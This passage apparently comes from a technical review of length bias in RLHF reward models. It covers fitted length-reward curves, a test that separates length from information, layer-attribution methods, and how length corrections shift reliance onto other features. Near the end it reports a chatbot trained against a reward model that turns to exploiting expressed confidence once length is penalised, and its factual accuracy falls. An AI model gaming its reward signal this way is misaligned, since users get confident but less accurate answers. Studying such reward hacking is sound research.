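Rewards may not rise linearly with length. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) fitted the relation between length and reward for reward models they trained on 30,000 examples of helpful and harmless dialogue. They gave a small network only the token count of each response and trained its output to correlate with the reward as strongly as possible. The output that correlates best is the average reward at each length, up to a shift and rescaling. The fitted curve is nearly straight below 100 tokens, then flattens and in some cases falls slightly.

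A linear direction in activation space is compatible with a curve of this kind, because the score is linear in p·h but p·h need not be linear in the number of tokens. Suppose each doubling of length moves the hidden state one unit along p, and p·w is 1. Going from 25 to 100 tokens then adds 2 points, and so does going from 100 to 400. The second step adds only a quarter as much reward per token, but the states still lie on one straight line.

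A falling curve needs another explanation. Very long answers may contain more repetition, which lowers the reward along other directions, or length itself may follow a curve through activation space. For example, suppose t is the length in hundreds of tokens, the state is (t, t²), and the head has weights (2, −0.5). The reward is then 2t − 0.5t², which peaks at 200 tokens. A length direction from answers of 50 and 100 tokens has a cosine of 0.34 with the head, while one from answers of 300 and 400 tokens has a cosine of −0.10, although each is accurate for its own range.

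In the maths experiment, even the unpadded answers averaged more than the 100 tokens at which the fitted curve flattens. The reward models in that experiment could therefore penalise padding at these lengths and still reward going from 30 words to 80. This is only a possibility, because Zhao and colleagues studied different reward models.

One could test for curvature by grouping responses by length, averaging the hidden states in each group, and comparing the differences between successive averages. If these differences are parallel, one direction is enough to represent length, even if they vary in size, but if their direction changes, representing length takes at least two dimensions.

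Zhao and colleagues used the fitted curve to correct the reward model, alternating between refitting the curve and training the model's scores to be uncorrelated with it. They compared the result with ODIN, which penalises only linear correlation with token count. The table gives accuracy separately for test pairs where annotators chose the longer response and pairs where they chose the shorter one.

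| Starting model and method | Longer response chosen (%) | Shorter response chosen (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 80.7 | 56.9 | 23.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ODIN | 78.6 | 59.5 | 19.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fitted curve | 73.6 | 65.7 | 7.9 |
| Gemma2-9B, ordinary | 80.9 | 47.6 | 33.2 |
| Gemma2-9B, ODIN | 76.8 | 56.7 | 20.1 |
| Gemma2-9B, fitted curve | 69.1 | 66.4 | 2.7 |

The smaller gaps are consistent with a straight line missing part of the bias. But the two methods also differ in their architecture and training schedule, and Zhao and colleagues did not report testing their own method with a line instead of a curve. The curve also pools responses to different prompts, so its shape may partly reflect which questions get long answers.

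### Length or information

Longer answers often contain more information, and a good scorer should reward useful information. Hu, Song and colleagues tried to separate the effect of length from the effect of information in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024). They used GPT-4 as the judge, and it compared pairs of answers directly, so the results are only indirect evidence about reward models with a scalar head.

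Hu and colleagues divide the quality of an answer into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers properties such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity, which they define as independent of length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer. They measure it by conditional entropy, which is roughly the uncertainty about the answer's content given the instruction. They asked GPT-4 for several kinds of answer and compared each kind with GPT-4's ordinary answers, so a win rate of 50 per cent means that neither was preferred.

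- Copying the ordinary answer three times greatly increases its length without adding information. Its win rate fell below 50 per cent.
- Long answers full of broad, unrelated details, with about the same information mass as ordinary ones, also won much less than half the time.
- Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, and ordinary answers beat concise ones. Information mass increased in the same order.

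A judge that rewarded only token count would have preferred the copied answers, so the first result rules out that explanation for GPT-4. It doesn't rule out a smaller bonus for length, because pasting an answer three times is an obvious flaw that could outweigh the bonus. The framework also makes such a bonus hard to detect, because information mass rises with word count in the data and Hu and colleagues can attribute any penalty for a long answer to lower desirability.

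The equivalent test has barely been tried on reward models. Nadaf's library includes a repetition test that compares a single statement of a fact with the same fact restated three times, but the published result comes from only one pair.

Human ratings of verbosity don't separate length from information either. Under the annotation guidelines in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), two responses of the same length can get opposite ratings, depending on the prompt, and a response can count as verbose because it repeats itself or because it is rich in detail.

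A content-matched test would vary length and information separately. For each question, one could write four answers:

| Answer | Separate facts | Tokens | p·h if p encodes length | p·h if p encodes information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 3 | 100 | low | low |
| Padded | 3 | 300 | high | low |
| Detailed | 9 | 300 | high | high |
| Dense | 9 | 100 | low | high |

The four answers also give two new directions. The average state of the padded and detailed answers minus that of the brief and dense answers gives a direction for length with the number of facts held constant. The average state of the dense and detailed answers minus that of the brief and padded answers gives a direction for information with length held constant. The cosine of each direction with w would show which the head rewards, and their cosines with the original p would show what the maths contrast captured. All four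 answers should end with the same sentence, because h comes from the last token.

If the head rewards information, removing p could make the reward model worse. Zhao and colleagues raise a related doubt about their own method. They note that people often prefer thorough explanations, which tend to be longer, so the correct correlation between reward and length may not be zero.

### Where the network computes length

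Nadaf used two methods to find where in the network a preference comes from. Attribution measures each component's contribution along w, and patching swaps a component's activations between the two answers. The components were the attention and feed-forward parts of each of the 32 layers, 64 in all.

The finding that attribution and patching rank components differently is based on just three preference pairs per model, one each for helpfulness, correctness and safety. The individual rank correlations ranged from −0.445 to +0.125. On the helpfulness pair in Skywork v0.2, attribution ranked the last three feed-forward layers highest, with contributions of 5.6, 1.9 and 0.9 points. The first feed-forward layer had the largest effect under patching, at 30.3 points.

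Nadaf's explanation is that the late layers have parallel paths that can compensate for a change, while later layers cannot repair damage to the early ones. A 30-point effect from a patch seems too large to represent the preference itself, since the average score gap on the helpfulness pairs was 6.4. After the shared prompt, the patch puts one answer's activations in positions where the other answer has different words. At the first layer, this probably scrambles the text for every layer above, so a large effect there doesn't mean that the first layer evaluates helpfulness.

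None of the three pairs tested verbosity, and the patching method is poorly suited to testing it because it does not simply swap a long answer for a short one. When the two answers differ in length, the library copies activations only up to the end of the shorter one. If the preferred answer is longer, the patch leaves the component's activation unchanged at that answer's last token, from which the head computes the score. If the preferred answer is shorter, its last token receives an activation from partway through the longer one.

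Nadaf also tracked how the score gap develops across layers by taking the dot product of each layer's last-token state with w. On 95 verbosity pairs in Skywork v0.2, the gap first reached half its final size 93 per cent of the way through the network on average, about the same as for the other kinds of pair. This measures when the difference lines up with w. The network can encode the answer's length much earlier, as the early-layer probes on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct suggest, and late layers may only move existing information into a direction that the head uses.

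### Reliance on length depends on the responses

A reward model's dependence on length also varies with the responses that researchers use to measure it. *Reward Bias Substitution* makes this precise with a definition of linear reliance. Let Φ be a column vector of measurable features of a response, such as length, expressed confidence and agreement with the user. The linear reliance of the reward r on these features is:

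g = (E[ΦΦᵀ])⁻¹ E[Φr]

The coefficients g come from a least-squares regression of the reward r on all the features at once. For a single feature φ with mean zero, g is E[φr]/E[φ²], where E is the average over a stated distribution of prompts and responses that the paper calls the audit distribution. A standard correction for length subtracts the length coefficient times length from the score, which makes the new length coefficient exactly zero on that distribution.

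The corrected slope need not be zero on other responses. In the curved example above, the reward was 2t − 0.5t², with t in hundreds of tokens. If the audit responses are spread evenly around 100 tokens, the regression slope is 1 point per 100 tokens, and subtracting t brings it to zero. For responses spread evenly around 300 tokens, the original slope is −1, so the same correction doubles the length penalty by lowering the slope to −2.

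The coefficient can change even without curvature, because it absorbs the effect of any feature missing from Φ. Suppose a model gives 1 point per 100 tokens and 2 points per worked step, and the audit responses contain one extra step for every 200 tokens. Regressing the reward on length alone gives a coefficient of 2 points per 100 tokens. But if a chatbot adds words without adding steps, its reward rises by only 1 point per 100 tokens, so subtracting 2 would turn a mild preference for length into a penalty.

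Reinforcement learning is likely to cause such a shift. With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the optimal chatbot answers prompt x with response y with probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β), where π_ref is the starting model, r is the reward, and β is the strength of the penalty. High-scoring responses become more common, and so do their features. The paper proves that in some cases the same correction, with identical results on the audit distribution, can succeed or do harm depending only on the starting model.

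Once p is fixed, the cosine between p and w and the weight p·w do not depend on which outputs are scored, but the relation between p·h and token count can. A direction that separates padded maths answers from ordinary ones may track something other than length in the outputs of a chatbot trained to score highly on the reward model. To show that it still represents length, one would need to measure p·h against token count again on those outputs.

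In one experiment, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was trained against Skywork V2 Llama 8B, with 0, 4 or 8 points subtracted from the reward per 100 tokens. Between no penalty and the largest penalty, the average response fell from 204 to 170 tokens, expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56 to 41 per cent. The paper attributes this to the chatbot exploiting confidence once it could no longer gain reward through length. The experiment penalised tokens rather than ablating a direction, but it shows that a correction aimed only at length can also change features that vary with length.

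They also tested a published calibration method that fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it. On AlpacaEval, the average size of the pooled correlation across five reward models fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the correlation became negative in all four newer models, and in three of them it was further from zero than before. On GSM8K, after calibration, the within-prompt correlations were positive in all five models and larger than before in the four newer ones.
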